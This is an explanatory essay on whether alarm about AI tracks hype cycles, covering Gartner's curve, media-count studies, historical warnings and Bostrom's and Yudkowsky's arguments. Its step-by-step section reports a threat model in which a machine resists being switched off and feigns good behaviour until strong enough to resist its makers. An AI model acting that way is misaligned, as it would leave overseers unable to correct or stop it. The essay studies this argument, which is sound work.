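# Public and Expert Alarm about AI: Whether It Follows Hype Cycles, and How Engineers Received Bostrom and Yudkowsky

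## What a hype cycle is, and which writings are in question

Alarm about artificial intelligence (AI) is the publicly voiced worry that AI systems could escape human control or end humanity. It is different from the fear that AI will take jobs, entrench bias or erode privacy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky have done the most to supply arguments for this alarm. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Yudkowsky has written about the danger since the early 2000s and published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares in 2025.

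Observers disagree about why alarm about AI rises and falls. Some see it as another technology panic, like earlier ones over radio and comic books, that comes and goes with the publicity for new products. Others see it as a late response to AI systems that keep getting better. If alarm is mostly fashion, a government can wait for it to pass, but if it tracks what the systems can do, waiting may be a mistake. People also disagree about how AI developers received Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and about how much the developers' judgment should count.

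### The hype cycle and its critics

Hype ordinarily means overblown promotion, but for this subject it is more useful to include any public claim about a technology that goes beyond the evidence, whether it promises benefits or threatens harm. Bareis, in *Ask Me Anything!*, a study of how chatbots became famous, defines hype more narrowly, as the emotional staging and circulation of an attractive future that somebody has exaggerated for gain. The study draws on company websites, the remarks of prominent technology figures (Bostrom among them) and *New York Times* articles from November 2022 to August 2024. Bareis counts the pairing of doomsday with salvation as one of four ingredients of the publicity, so on this account alarm is part of the hype. That conclusion follows partly from the definition, which describes a promoter who does not care whether a claim is true. Calling a warning hype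 in that sense therefore assumes that the person giving it is insincere.

The hype cycle is a curve of expectations for a new technology over time, introduced by the technology consultancy Gartner in 1995. A product launch or technical breakthrough gets people talking (the "innovation trigger"). Expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations", fall into a "trough of disillusionment", recover along a "slope of enlightenment" and level off on a "plateau of productivity", where the technology is in ordinary use. Gartner regularly places dozens of technologies on the curve and offers the result to clients as "an objective map" of risks and opportunities. Generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, was at the top of the 2023 chart. A year later it had fallen to the edge of the trough, according to THE Journal's *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024).

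The analysts were judging a commercial matter. Their complaints that year about cloud AI services, which are closely related to generative AI, concerned capacity, reliability, the frequency of model updates and fluctuating costs. Two years later, Gartner (2026) reported that worry about generative AI had moved from what the models can do to whether applications work reliably and pay for themselves. It also reported that only 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. None of this bears on whether a model could escape human control. A product can disappoint its buyers while the underlying models rapidly become more capable, and a chart of the buyers' mood would not show that improvement.

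A deeper problem is that nobody has fixed what the curve plots. In an early explainer, Gartner (2003) plotted visibility against maturity, while the later charts plot expectations against time. A product can be highly visible when expectations for it are low, for example because it has just failed. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, call the variable equivocal and compare the curve with the older S-curve of innovation research, which counts adopters. An S-curve shows little or nothing before the first adoption. The hype cycle covers that earlier period, but it plots a quantity that investors, engineers and newspaper readers may each see differently.

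Most tests of the curve have found problems with it. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, reviewed Gartner's reports on energy and utilities for 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. They checked three of them (tidal power, a form of coal gasification and photovoltaics) against counts of news articles and search requests. They wrote that they "must strongly criticize" the method, and urged Gartner to base it on a mathematical model. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own databases and reported "incongruences".

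*Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (The Economist, 2024) traced technologies through Gartner's charts and estimated that perhaps a fifth went all the way from innovation through excitement and despondency to wide use. Six in ten of those that fell into the trough did not recover. These figures imply that only about half of all the technologies fell into the trough, since the four in ten that recovered make up the fifth that completed the cycle. Cloud computing rose without a bust, while carbon nanotubes have yet to recover from theirs. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told the magazine that the underlying material was "vibe-based data", which also limits The Economist's estimate because it relies on Gartner's placements.

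Expectations for new technologies do overshoot. Shi and Herniman cite work by Alkemade and Suurs, who analysed several thousand public statements about Dutch biofuels from 2000 to 2008 and found signs of hype in all three technologies they covered. But technologies do not reliably follow the hype cycle's fixed sequence, and AI fits it poorly because the curve describes a single cycle and AI has been through more than one. Funding and interest collapsed after disappointed promises in periods known as AI winters, which The Economist dates to the 1970s and the 1990s. The Economist also reports that research interest in AI was declining as late as 2020. The claim that alarm about AI "follows the hype cycle" therefore cannot be tested until someone specifies the measurable thing that alarm follows, such as news coverage, investment, sales or scores on tests of ability.

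### Two accounts of recurring worry

Political science has an older model of public worry, called the issue-attention cycle. Downs (1972) proposed it in *Up and Down with Ecology*, when Americans had suddenly become anxious about the environment. He claimed that the public's sense of crisis reflects changes in real conditions less than it reflects a cycle of rising interest and then boredom. The cycle has five stages. First, a bad condition exists but few people notice it. Second, some event sets off alarm, together with great confidence that society can fix the problem. Third, people learn what the fix would cost. Fourth, interest declines because some people lose heart, others feel threatened and the rest are bored, while a newer issue competes for their attention. Fifth, the problem lingers, with occasional revivals of interest.

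Simonpoli (2023), a student guide to the theory, lists the features of problems that go through the cycle. Most people suffer from the problem much less than some minority does, and the arrangements behind it benefit a majority or a powerful few. The speed of the cycle depends on how dramatic the problem is, because news has to compete with other entertainment. Alarm about AI strongly fits the first two features, since superintelligence has not yet killed anyone and AI benefits the rich companies that build it. If Downs is right, fear of extinction is unlikely to stay on the front pages for long. But Downs had in mind conditions that stay much the same while attention comes and goes. AI is changing fast, so swings in attention to it may well be responses to changes in AI itself.

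Downs offered the cycle as an impression and measured nothing. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, took up the measuring. As a gauge of political attention they used 2,071 events in the life of US federal bodies between 1933 and 1982: foundings, replacements and abolitions. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, and the peaks came either during the period of greatest public concern or just after it. They also tested a remark that Downs had made in passing, that attention falls after the peak but does not fall all the way back. In five policy areas, defence and welfare among them, activity was on average 66% greater after the peak decade than before it. (Housing, on their own figures, was about as busy after its peak in the 1940s as it had been before.)

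Changes to government offices are a crude measure of public fear. But if each wave of attention leaves people a little more worried about AI than before, alarm can grow for decades even without technical progress. Rising worry in polls would then be weak evidence that people are responding to the technology itself.

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Orben defines a technology panic as a time when the general population worries intensely about a certain technology. In Orben's account, politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no theory that carries over from the previous technology, so they start from scratch, and before they have much to tell policymakers, the worry moves to a newer technology. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted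 to radio and film crime dramas. Others later made similar claims about comic books, television, video games and social media. According to Orben, people moved on from these worries without the evidence ever settling them.

AI may be the next item on that list, but it fits imperfectly. Orben's cases concern children and their leisure, and the adults who raise the alarm tend to think they are immune, whereas people who fear extinction count themselves among the potential victims, and some of them build AI. The panics she describes also grow as a technology enters ordinary homes (Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million in 1940), so a panic of this type should rise with the number of users and have little to do with laboratory results. A list of old fears that now look quaint is also no guide to how often such fears turn out to be right. And Orben does not treat delay as safe. She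 cites David Collingridge's argument that by the time a technology's harms are plain, society has grown around it and control has become slow and expensive. Bostrom makes a similar argument for starting early.

### The writings

Yudkowsky came first. Born in 1979, he dropped out of middle school because of poor health, taught himself, and founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. His early work was on "friendly AI", the problem of designing a powerful machine whose goals stay good for people even as it learns and changes. In 2004 he proposed that such a machine should pursue what people would want under ideal conditions of knowledge and moral reflection. In a 2008 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, he warned against measuring machines by human standards. He wrote that people put the village idiot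 and Einstein at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence, but that the two are almost the same point on the scale of possible minds, so a machine that improves steadily will seem to improve suddenly.

From 2006 to 2009, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were the main writers on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. In February 2009 Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a website devoted to better reasoning. The network that grew around it is known as the rationalist community. It overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of effort or money, and whose donors have funded much of the work on AI risk.

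Bostrom, then at Oxford, drew on Yudkowsky's work and presented the ideas in academic form. The title of his book, *Superintelligence*, is his term for an intellect far better than the best humans in nearly every field. Bostrom did not claim to know whether human-level AI would take years, decades or centuries. The book opens with a fable about sparrows who go looking for an owl's egg, hoping to raise a strong servant, and put off the question of how to tame an owl. Elon Musk and Bill Gates both recommended the book. In 2015, shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman called it the best thing he had read on the risks of AI.

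Yudkowsky became more pessimistic in tone. In 2022 he posted *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which gives some forty reasons to expect that people will fail to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match humans across the full range of tasks. His central reason is that the first attempt to control a system able to kill everyone has to succeed, and methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on that one. In *Time* magazine in 2023 he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, the computations that produce new models, and wrote that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre to enforce it. His 2025 book with Soares made the case to general readers and became a bestseller, though reviews were sharply divided.

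### The argument, step by step

Begin with a machine that is about as good at AI research as the people who built it. It can improve its own design, the improved version can do the same job better, and the gains feed on themselves. The mathematician I. J. Good described this process, the intelligence explosion, in the 1960s. Bostrom turned it into a ratio. The rate at which a system's intelligence *I* grows equals the effort that goes into improving it, *O*, divided by the difficulty of improving it further, *R* (his word is "recalcitrance"):

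d*I*/d*t* = *O* / *R*

Once the system does most of the work on itself, *O* grows in proportion to *I*. If *R*, the difficulty of making further improvements, stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If *R* rises in proportion to *I*, growth is linear, and if *R* rises faster than that, progress slows. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig point out in the field's standard textbook that computational complexity theory limits how efficiently any algorithm can solve certain problems. Strong enough limits would rule out an intelligence explosion.

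Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine need not have decent aims. If the machine's only goal were to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still open when Bostrom wrote, it would benefit from having more computers, staying switched on, keeping its goal unchanged and becoming more intelligent. A machine with a quite different goal would have reason to seek the same things, a claim known as instrumental convergence. In Bostrom's example, the machine turns the whole Earth into computing equipment. It does this without malice towards people, because their bodies and the ground beneath them are material it can use.

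The makers would object and try to switch the machine off. But a machine that could foresee this would have a reason to prevent it, perhaps by behaving well until it was strong enough to resist. If it surpassed human ability quickly, its makers would get no second attempt, and the result would be an existential catastrophe. Existential risk is usually defined as the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential.

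Yudkowsky and Soares add a premise about how companies now make AI. Engineers train a network of billions or trillions of numbers, whose workings nobody can fully read, and keep what performs well, rather than writing the model line by line. This training selects for competence at reaching goals without letting anyone specify which goals, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it "vanishingly unlikely" that the result will share human values. They compare the contest between humans and such an AI to a game against the chess program Stockfish, in which a human player can't predict the program's moves but can predict that it will win.

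The extra premise, about the unreliability of training, is needed because orthogonality establishes only that a powerful machine could have an alien goal, not that it will. Instrumental convergence assumes a machine that pursues a goal steadily over long periods. Loss of control requires a failure that is fast or hidden, because people would have time to correct a slow and visible one. A reader can accept any step and reject the next, which partly explains why people who have read the same books report such different values of p(doom), the slang for a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Someone who gives each of four successive steps a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, arrives at about 6%, while someone who gives each step 90% arrives at about 66%. Bostrom concluded that the problem is hard and that people should start on it early,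 and Yudkowsky concluded that every country must stop developing powerful AI. Opponents call people with a high p(doom) "doomers", usually disparagingly.

### Four patterns to look for

A capability measure is a repeated test of what AI systems can do. Comparing such measures with polls or counts of newspaper articles might help distinguish four patterns.

| Pattern | What it predicts | What would count against it |
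|---|---|---|
| Alarm follows capability | Alarm rises as test results improve, perhaps with a lag, and people who see the results early become alarmed early | Long falls in alarm during rapid progress |
| Alarm follows prominent statements and incidents | Jumps within days or weeks of an open letter, a famous scientist's warning or an accident, then decay, perhaps to a raised floor | Large shifts with no such event near them |
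| Alarm follows hype about benefits | Fear and optimism rise and fall together, and AI winters and market slumps are quiet times for both | Rising alarm while investors and buyers are disappointed |
| Alarm grows steadily whatever happens | A smooth climb that ignores releases, scandals and markets | Plateaus, reversals or sudden jumps |

These patterns can overlap. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, gained 100 million users in two months. It was a technical advance, a media event and the start of an investment boom, so any alarm that followed it fits three rows of the table. Incidents are also hard to separate from capability, since a more able system can do more damage when something goes wrong. Different patterns may hold on different timescales, with alarm following statements and scandals over weeks and technical progress over decades. Correlations over long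 periods are nearly worthless as evidence, because any two things that both rise will correlate.

The patterns are easiest to tell apart when they predict different things, as they did in the middle of 2024. Gartner then had generative AI sliding towards the trough, and The Economist reported a 10% fall in the share prices of the Western firms driving the boom. Fear should have eased then if it follows hype about AI's benefits, but there was no reason for it to ease if it follows capability and the models were still improving. Even a clear answer would not show whether the fear is justified, since people can reach a true belief by following fashion or a false one by studying test scores carefully.

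The word "engineer" also covers people in very different positions. Academic AI researchers publish their work and depend less on any one company. Staff of AI companies see systems before the public does, and their pay depends on those systems succeeding. Software developers in general mostly use AI as customers. Some people have held more than one of these positions. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in physics for work on neural networks, was both a professor and a Google employee. Readers can therefore learn little about working programmers' views from a survey of conference authors, or about the laboratories from an angry thread on a programmers' forum. It is also far from clear that being good at building a system makes someone good at forecasting how its successors will affect the world, which is what Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote about.

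## Alarm about AI in the historical record and in newspaper counts

Warnings that machines might take control are almost as old as the electronic computer. In 1951 Alan Turing said that machine thinking, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take over at some stage. Muehlhauser (2012) collected this remark and other early warnings in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. AI did not yet exist as a field of research, so Turing cannot have been following hype about it. From the mid-1950s AI researchers made bold public promises, so it is harder to tell whether later warnings were reactions to those promises, to working programs or to neither.

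Muehlhauser (2016) read or skimmed several histories of AI and looked up the original sources of many forecasts to see whether past hype was a reason to discount present forecasts. He did this for Open Philanthropy, a funder that was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority (Karnofsky 2016, *Some Background on Open Philanthropy's Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). His employer therefore had some stake in the answer, but he quotes his sources at length, so readers can check his work.

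Muehlhauser places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, and he thinks people exaggerate some of the famous examples. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". But in the same passage Simon said people would keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser also found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in one collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. The collection is therefore weak evidence of what experts used to believe.

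### Warnings before Bostrom's book

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common view that nothing can come out of a machine except what people have put in. He argued that machines act faster than their operators think, so people may not understand what a machine is doing until it is too late to step in. He also argued that machines do exactly what their instructions say. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might win on points while losing the country. Bostrom makes the same argument with a more powerful machine, one that turns the Earth into computing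 equipment.

Wiener's evidence was modest. Checkers programs could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, although they were clumsy in the endgame. Some of his friends expected master-level chess within 10 to 25 years, but he declined to make a forecast. In 1952 he had been much calmer, describing the computer as far below the brain in organisation and complexity. Machines had started to learn from experience between the two papers, so his alarm seems to have followed a result.

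Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* later in 1960. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a long article in *Fortune*, reported his reasons. Samuel said that his program beat him because of its perfect memory and great speed, and that it used no technique a person could not know. He said it would never have a will of its own. He argued that programmers must understand intelligence better than the machine does to teach it, so machines could improve only as human understanding improved, and people would stay on top. He allowed one exception, an artificial brain complex enough to act independently, but thought that anyone making a reasonable copy of the brain's connections was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on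 the same night.

Wiener and Samuel disagreed about whether people can build a capable machine that they do not understand. Samuel thought they could not. The trained networks behind today's models show that he was wrong, but not that Wiener was right about the consequences. Looking back in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that his fears were largely unjustified, which was a fair reading of events at the time.

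In 1964, Burck listed three main fears about computers: that they would cause mass unemployment, that they would become intelligent enough to make most people humiliatingly inferior, and that people would hand over moral and social decisions to them. Extinction was not among these fears, though he opened with Frankenstein's monster. He dismissed the first fear and relied on Samuel to answer the other two.

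I. J. Good's essay on the intelligence explosion, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, appeared the next year, when no chess program could play much better than an advanced novice. Good reasoned from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine, roughly what Bostrom later called a superintelligence, and did not rely on any recent result. People now cite the essay as a founding document of alarm, but it begins by urging speed: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Like others at the time, he was optimistic about how soon it would arrive. According to Muehlhauser, Good guessed 1978 in 1962, and in 1970 he guessed about 1994, give or take ten years.

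In 1970 *Life* magazine published *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an alarming story about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The story presented the robot as the "fearsome reality of a machine with a mind of its own". Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as saying that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years, reach genius level a few months later, and soon after that have "incalculable" powers. Other researchers supposedly thought 15 years more likely.

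Muehlhauser gives several reasons to distrust Darrach's account. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal and later said that Darrach had made up the quotation. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey and spent a lot of time with Darrach, said the team was changing computers during the visit and never demonstrated anything. Darrach misspelt the robot's name, called Turing "Ronald", and wrote that the robot could travel about the moon for months without direction from Earth. According to SRI's *Shakey the Robot*, it could plan, find routes and rearrange simple objects. Kuipers says it probably never travelled a kilometre in total. This alarm therefore rested on promises, some of which may have been invented. Darrach also reported that many computer scientists dismissed talk of computer autonomy as "cybernetic hoopla", and that most of these sceptics were engineers working on hardware. That sounds plausible,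 but it also comes from Darrach.

By then funding was running out. The US defence research agency ended its support for Shakey after 1971. Nils Nilsson, who had worked on the robot, told IEEE Spectrum in *SRI's Pioneering Mobile Robot Shakey Honored as IEEE Milestone* that the cause was the Mansfield amendment, which tied the agency's research to military missions. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill delivered a critical report on AI to Britain's research council. According to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, the government used it as the basis for ending support for AI research in all but two universities. Historians disagree about how severe this first AI winter was, and Nilsson called 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". But Muehlhauser's sources agree that by the early to mid-1970s most AI researchers had realised how hard human-level AI would be. Few of them discussed it afterwards as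 a medium-term prospect. Because promises and results disappointed at the same time, it is unclear from the 1970s which of the two alarm depends on.

The 1980s are a more useful case because the promises about AI took a different form. Companies bought expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to one narrow problem. One of them, R1, configured computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. Japan announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and the United States responded with a research consortium. Muehlhauser concludes that this second wave of hype was about useful commercial products and hardly at all about human-level machines. If alarm simply rose with hype about benefits, fear that machines would take over should have risen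 during the boom, but the newspaper counts show no such rise.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave his warning when AI was out of fashion. He told a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. *The Coming Technological Singularity* took up Good's argument and added the steady growth of computer hardware, but did not rely on any new AI system. Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* in April 2000, just after the dot-com boom had peaked. He worried that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might copy themselves, and he asked scientists to give up some lines of research. Joy was responding to promises about future technology, since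 his starting point was a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil about what computers would soon be able to do. He was also one of the best-known software engineers in the world, so the early alarm did not come only from outsiders.

These warnings are famous because later writers about AI risk looked for predecessors. They are evidence of what a few people thought, but very little evidence of how many others agreed.

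### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

Counting articles can measure attention without relying on famous names. Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, collected every *New York Times* article from January 1986 to May 2016, more than three million, and kept the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rated how far each paragraph was about AI, placed it on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic, and marked which items it contained from a list of hopes and concerns. The concerns included lost jobs, military uses, a lack of progress in the field, and loss of control, with examples from films such as *Ex Machina*.

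Fast and Horvitz measured attention to AI as the share of a newspaper's articles each year that were about AI, and concern about loss of control as the share of those AI articles that mentioned it. If attention rose while the second share stayed flat, readers would still come across more articles that mentioned losing control of AI.

Attention fell from 1987, when the market for expert systems collapsed, to its lowest point in 1995, then rose steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones two or three to one throughout the thirty years. Worry about lack of progress peaked in 1988. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s. The expert-systems boom therefore brought plentiful coverage but little fear of losing control, which counts against the idea that fear and commercial optimism always rise together.

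Fast and Horvitz do not claim to know what caused the rise in 2009, but they point to two possible causes. Neural networks had begun to work well on language and perception, and the *Times* had run a front-page story about a meeting where AI researchers discussed long-term risks (Horvitz had co-chaired the panel behind the meeting). Yearly totals cannot separate the effect of better technology from that of a prominent event, because the two came at about the same time. Later in the period, articles about loss of control or the lack of ethics in machines often cited Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, which suggests that famous speakers contributed to the coverage.

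The loss-of-control result is also less solid than the rise in attention. The workers found only 231 mentions in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average, so the figure for the 1980s must rest on a handful of articles. Because mentions were scarce, Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph if one of the three workers had marked it. They tested this rule on a different concern, military uses, and found that about one label in five was wrong. Requiring two workers to agree removed the errors but missed 41% of the true cases. They also trained a program on the newspaper labels and ran it on Reddit posts about AI from 2010 to 2015, where the share of posts about loss of control followed a similar trend. This extends the finding beyond one newspaper, though any mistakes in the labels would carry over to the program.

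Nguyen and Hekman studied four British and American outlets and found that reporting on AI declined after 2018. They suggested that the hype cycle had peaked that year. OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model far more capable than its predecessors, in 2020. If Nguyen and Hekman are right, the press was losing interest in AI during some of the years when the technology behind ChatGPT was being developed.

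### ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement

OpenAI followed ChatGPT with a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Musk, the textbook author Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

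*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares news coverage of AI in the six months before ChatGPT's launch with the six months after. It uses 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and the *Times of India*. The abstract reports a tenfold rise in media attention, but the averages given later in the paper, 132 articles a month before the launch and 842 after, amount to a little over sixfold. Some outlets had barely covered AI before the launch. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the sample date from the first six months.

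The team also used a program to label each sentence that mentioned AI with the kinds of situation it described, such as someone giving a warning or something being at risk. The share of articles with at least one danger label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and the warning label became about three times as common relative to the others. Two of the researchers then read 400 danger-related sentences, half from each period. The first judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the second's figures were 31% and 67.5%.

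The largest increase came from specific abuses such as fraud, deepfakes and cheating in exams, and most of the alarm was not about machines escaping control. The share of sentences about unspecified threats from AI roughly doubled, and some of those may reflect fear of losing control. The share of articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence (AGI) was about 1.9% in both periods, although the number of such articles rose from 15 to 100. A newspaper reader in 2023 was far more likely to read about AGI than a year earlier, mainly because newspapers published much more about AI.

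*An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), a study from the University of Málaga, counted headlines instead. The team collected 1,682 from ten European and American newspapers over the same twelve months, 273 from before ChatGPT's release and 1,409 from after. They scored each one on an "AI anxiety index", which rose by 10.59% overall. It rose by 61.41% in regional papers and fell by 6.82% in national ones, perhaps because the national papers had reporters who knew the subject. To build the index, the team started from features such as whether AI is the grammatical subject, whether the verb suits a human, whether there is a question mark and whether the headline mentions the future. The nine features they kept are not very consistent with one another (a reliability score of 0.587, where researchers usually want at least 0.7). The team also defined AI anxiety as a mistaken picture of what AI is, so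 the index does not separate well-founded warnings from silly ones.

Both studies end on 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement, and neither separates the effect of the March letter from that of ChatGPT or GPT-4. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) examined the same year at shorter intervals to try to observe a panic of the type Orben describes as it formed. They gathered 2,056 Dutch news articles about ChatGPT from January to October 2023 and surveyed the same panel of Dutch adults four times over those months. They then combined each person's reading habits with what the outlets they read had published in the four weeks before each survey.

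News taught people that ChatGPT existed. By the first of these rounds, in January and February, 56% had heard of it. Among those who had not, the researchers' model predicts that 54% of heavy readers of such news would hear of it by the next round, compared with 45% of light readers. But the number of articles soon peaked and began to fall, and their tone towards ChatGPT did not become more negative. Over the year, people came to expect a somewhat smaller and slightly better effect on society. How much news they read, and how negative it was, made no measurable difference to those expectations. Dubèl and colleagues found no clear sign of a panic.

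The March letter came out around the second of the four rounds, and the extinction statement fell between the second and third. The later rounds show no sign that either one frightened the Dutch public about ChatGPT. But the questions were about ChatGPT's effect on society, and someone could think the chatbot useful and still fear what later systems might do. Repeated polls about AI in general are a better guide to that fear, and in several countries they show growing concern.

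*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) has the widest sample for measuring how much AI coverage went to extinction. It covers 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes both 2023 documents. It used GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to identify and sort the harms. Of the 16,312 articles that reported a harm, 50.6% mentioned risks to society such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9% mentioned legal problems such as privacy and discrimination. Only 7.24% mentioned existential risks, a category that included loss of control, which is less than 3% of all the articles collected. Right-leaning outlets raised existential risks more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%), and European and Middle Eastern outlets raised them more often than outlets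 elsewhere. The model's sorting was mediocre, so the exact percentages matter less than the order.

Extinction was therefore a small part of the news about AI even in the years when it was supposedly everywhere, though a few vivid stories can still set the tone. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from June 2020 to September 2023 and found comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons or climate change in all three countries. They also found that journalists treated AI's arrival as inevitable but its course as open, which is different from simply repeating companies' promises.

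### The argument from failed alarms

Many people dismiss fear of AI because past alarms about technology proved false. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, James Lewis calls AI "the latest in a series of panics". His examples include a 1964 prediction of an age of famine, fears that the Earth could not support four billion people, and peak oil. He attributes the appeal of such stories to the larger audience that a frightening story attracts, and he thinks the real damage comes from rules that slow economic growth. He makes one exception for nuclear war, which he accepts was a genuine existential threat.

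Popular fears of this kind are also newer than Lewis's argument suggests. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) finds none during the Industrial Revolution and dates the first to the years after the First World War, when writers across the West expected ever stronger weapons to destroy civilisation. The essay concludes that demand for technological apocalypses greatly exceeds supply, but that readers should still judge each prediction on its own reasoning.

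The argument from past false alarms is statistically weaker than it sounds. A simple rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance that the next alarm is true at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* false alarms and no true ones. Ten false alarms give 1 in 12, or about 8%, and fifty give about 2%. Few people would board an aeroplane with a 2% chance of crashing. The rule also treats all alarms as alike, but past alarms differed. Some Victorian doctors worried that the motion of trains might drive passengers mad, but nobody seriously expected railways to end the human race. When a lawsuit in 2008 claimed that the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, physicists examined the idea and rejected it, but AI researchers have reached no such agreement about the danger from AI.

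Some alarms also look false because people acted on them. Programmers spent years repairing software before the year 2000, which is partly why there was no disaster on 1 January. Fear of modern weapons after 1918 helped bring about a treaty that limited warships, though it did not prevent another war, and the writers who predicted the bombing of cities were right.

The forecasts of people who warn about AI are a more relevant test, and some of them have failed. Good's dates passed without an ultraintelligent machine. Yudkowsky, at about twenty, expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. He has since mostly avoided giving dates. Vinge's thirty years ran out in 2023, though he had also said he would be surprised if the event came after 2030. In 2023, Hinton estimated that AI would be smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, a range that ends in 2043.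 The pause letter and the extinction statement contain no dated forecasts. OpenAI delayed releasing GPT-2 in 2019, which critics often bring up, because it was worried about disinformation and other misuse, not extinction.

The failed predictions so far are mostly about timing. Good and Vinge expected superhuman machines too early, which is a reason to be wary of precise dates from the same writers. It is weaker evidence against the claim that a superintelligence would be dangerous, because nobody has yet been able to test what they thought would happen once such machines existed. The small number of failed predictions is not strong evidence in the writers' favor either, because a prediction without a date can't be shown to be late. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that people often state long-range forecasts too loosely for anyone to judge them. The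 critics also have a point about policy. If someone asks for a halt at one level of capability and companies pass it without catastrophe, listeners will reasonably give the next request less weight, even though the first was not a false prediction.

Nobody can look back on a correct extinction warning. Suppose a civilisation has received twenty such warnings, each with a 10% chance of being true. Its chance of surviving all twenty is about 12%, but anyone alive to count the warnings will find that all of them failed, just as they would if the dangers had been imaginary. On one view, this record is therefore no evidence that the dangers were imaginary, because survivors would see it either way. Others reply that survival was much likelier if the dangers were imaginary, so being alive is some evidence that they were. Philosophers have not settled which reasoning is correct.

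The selection effect applies only to outcomes that leave no witnesses. Survivors can observe near misses and disasters that kill millions but not everyone, so the record of those events is ordinary evidence. For AI, that record consists of accidents and tests in which models behave badly.

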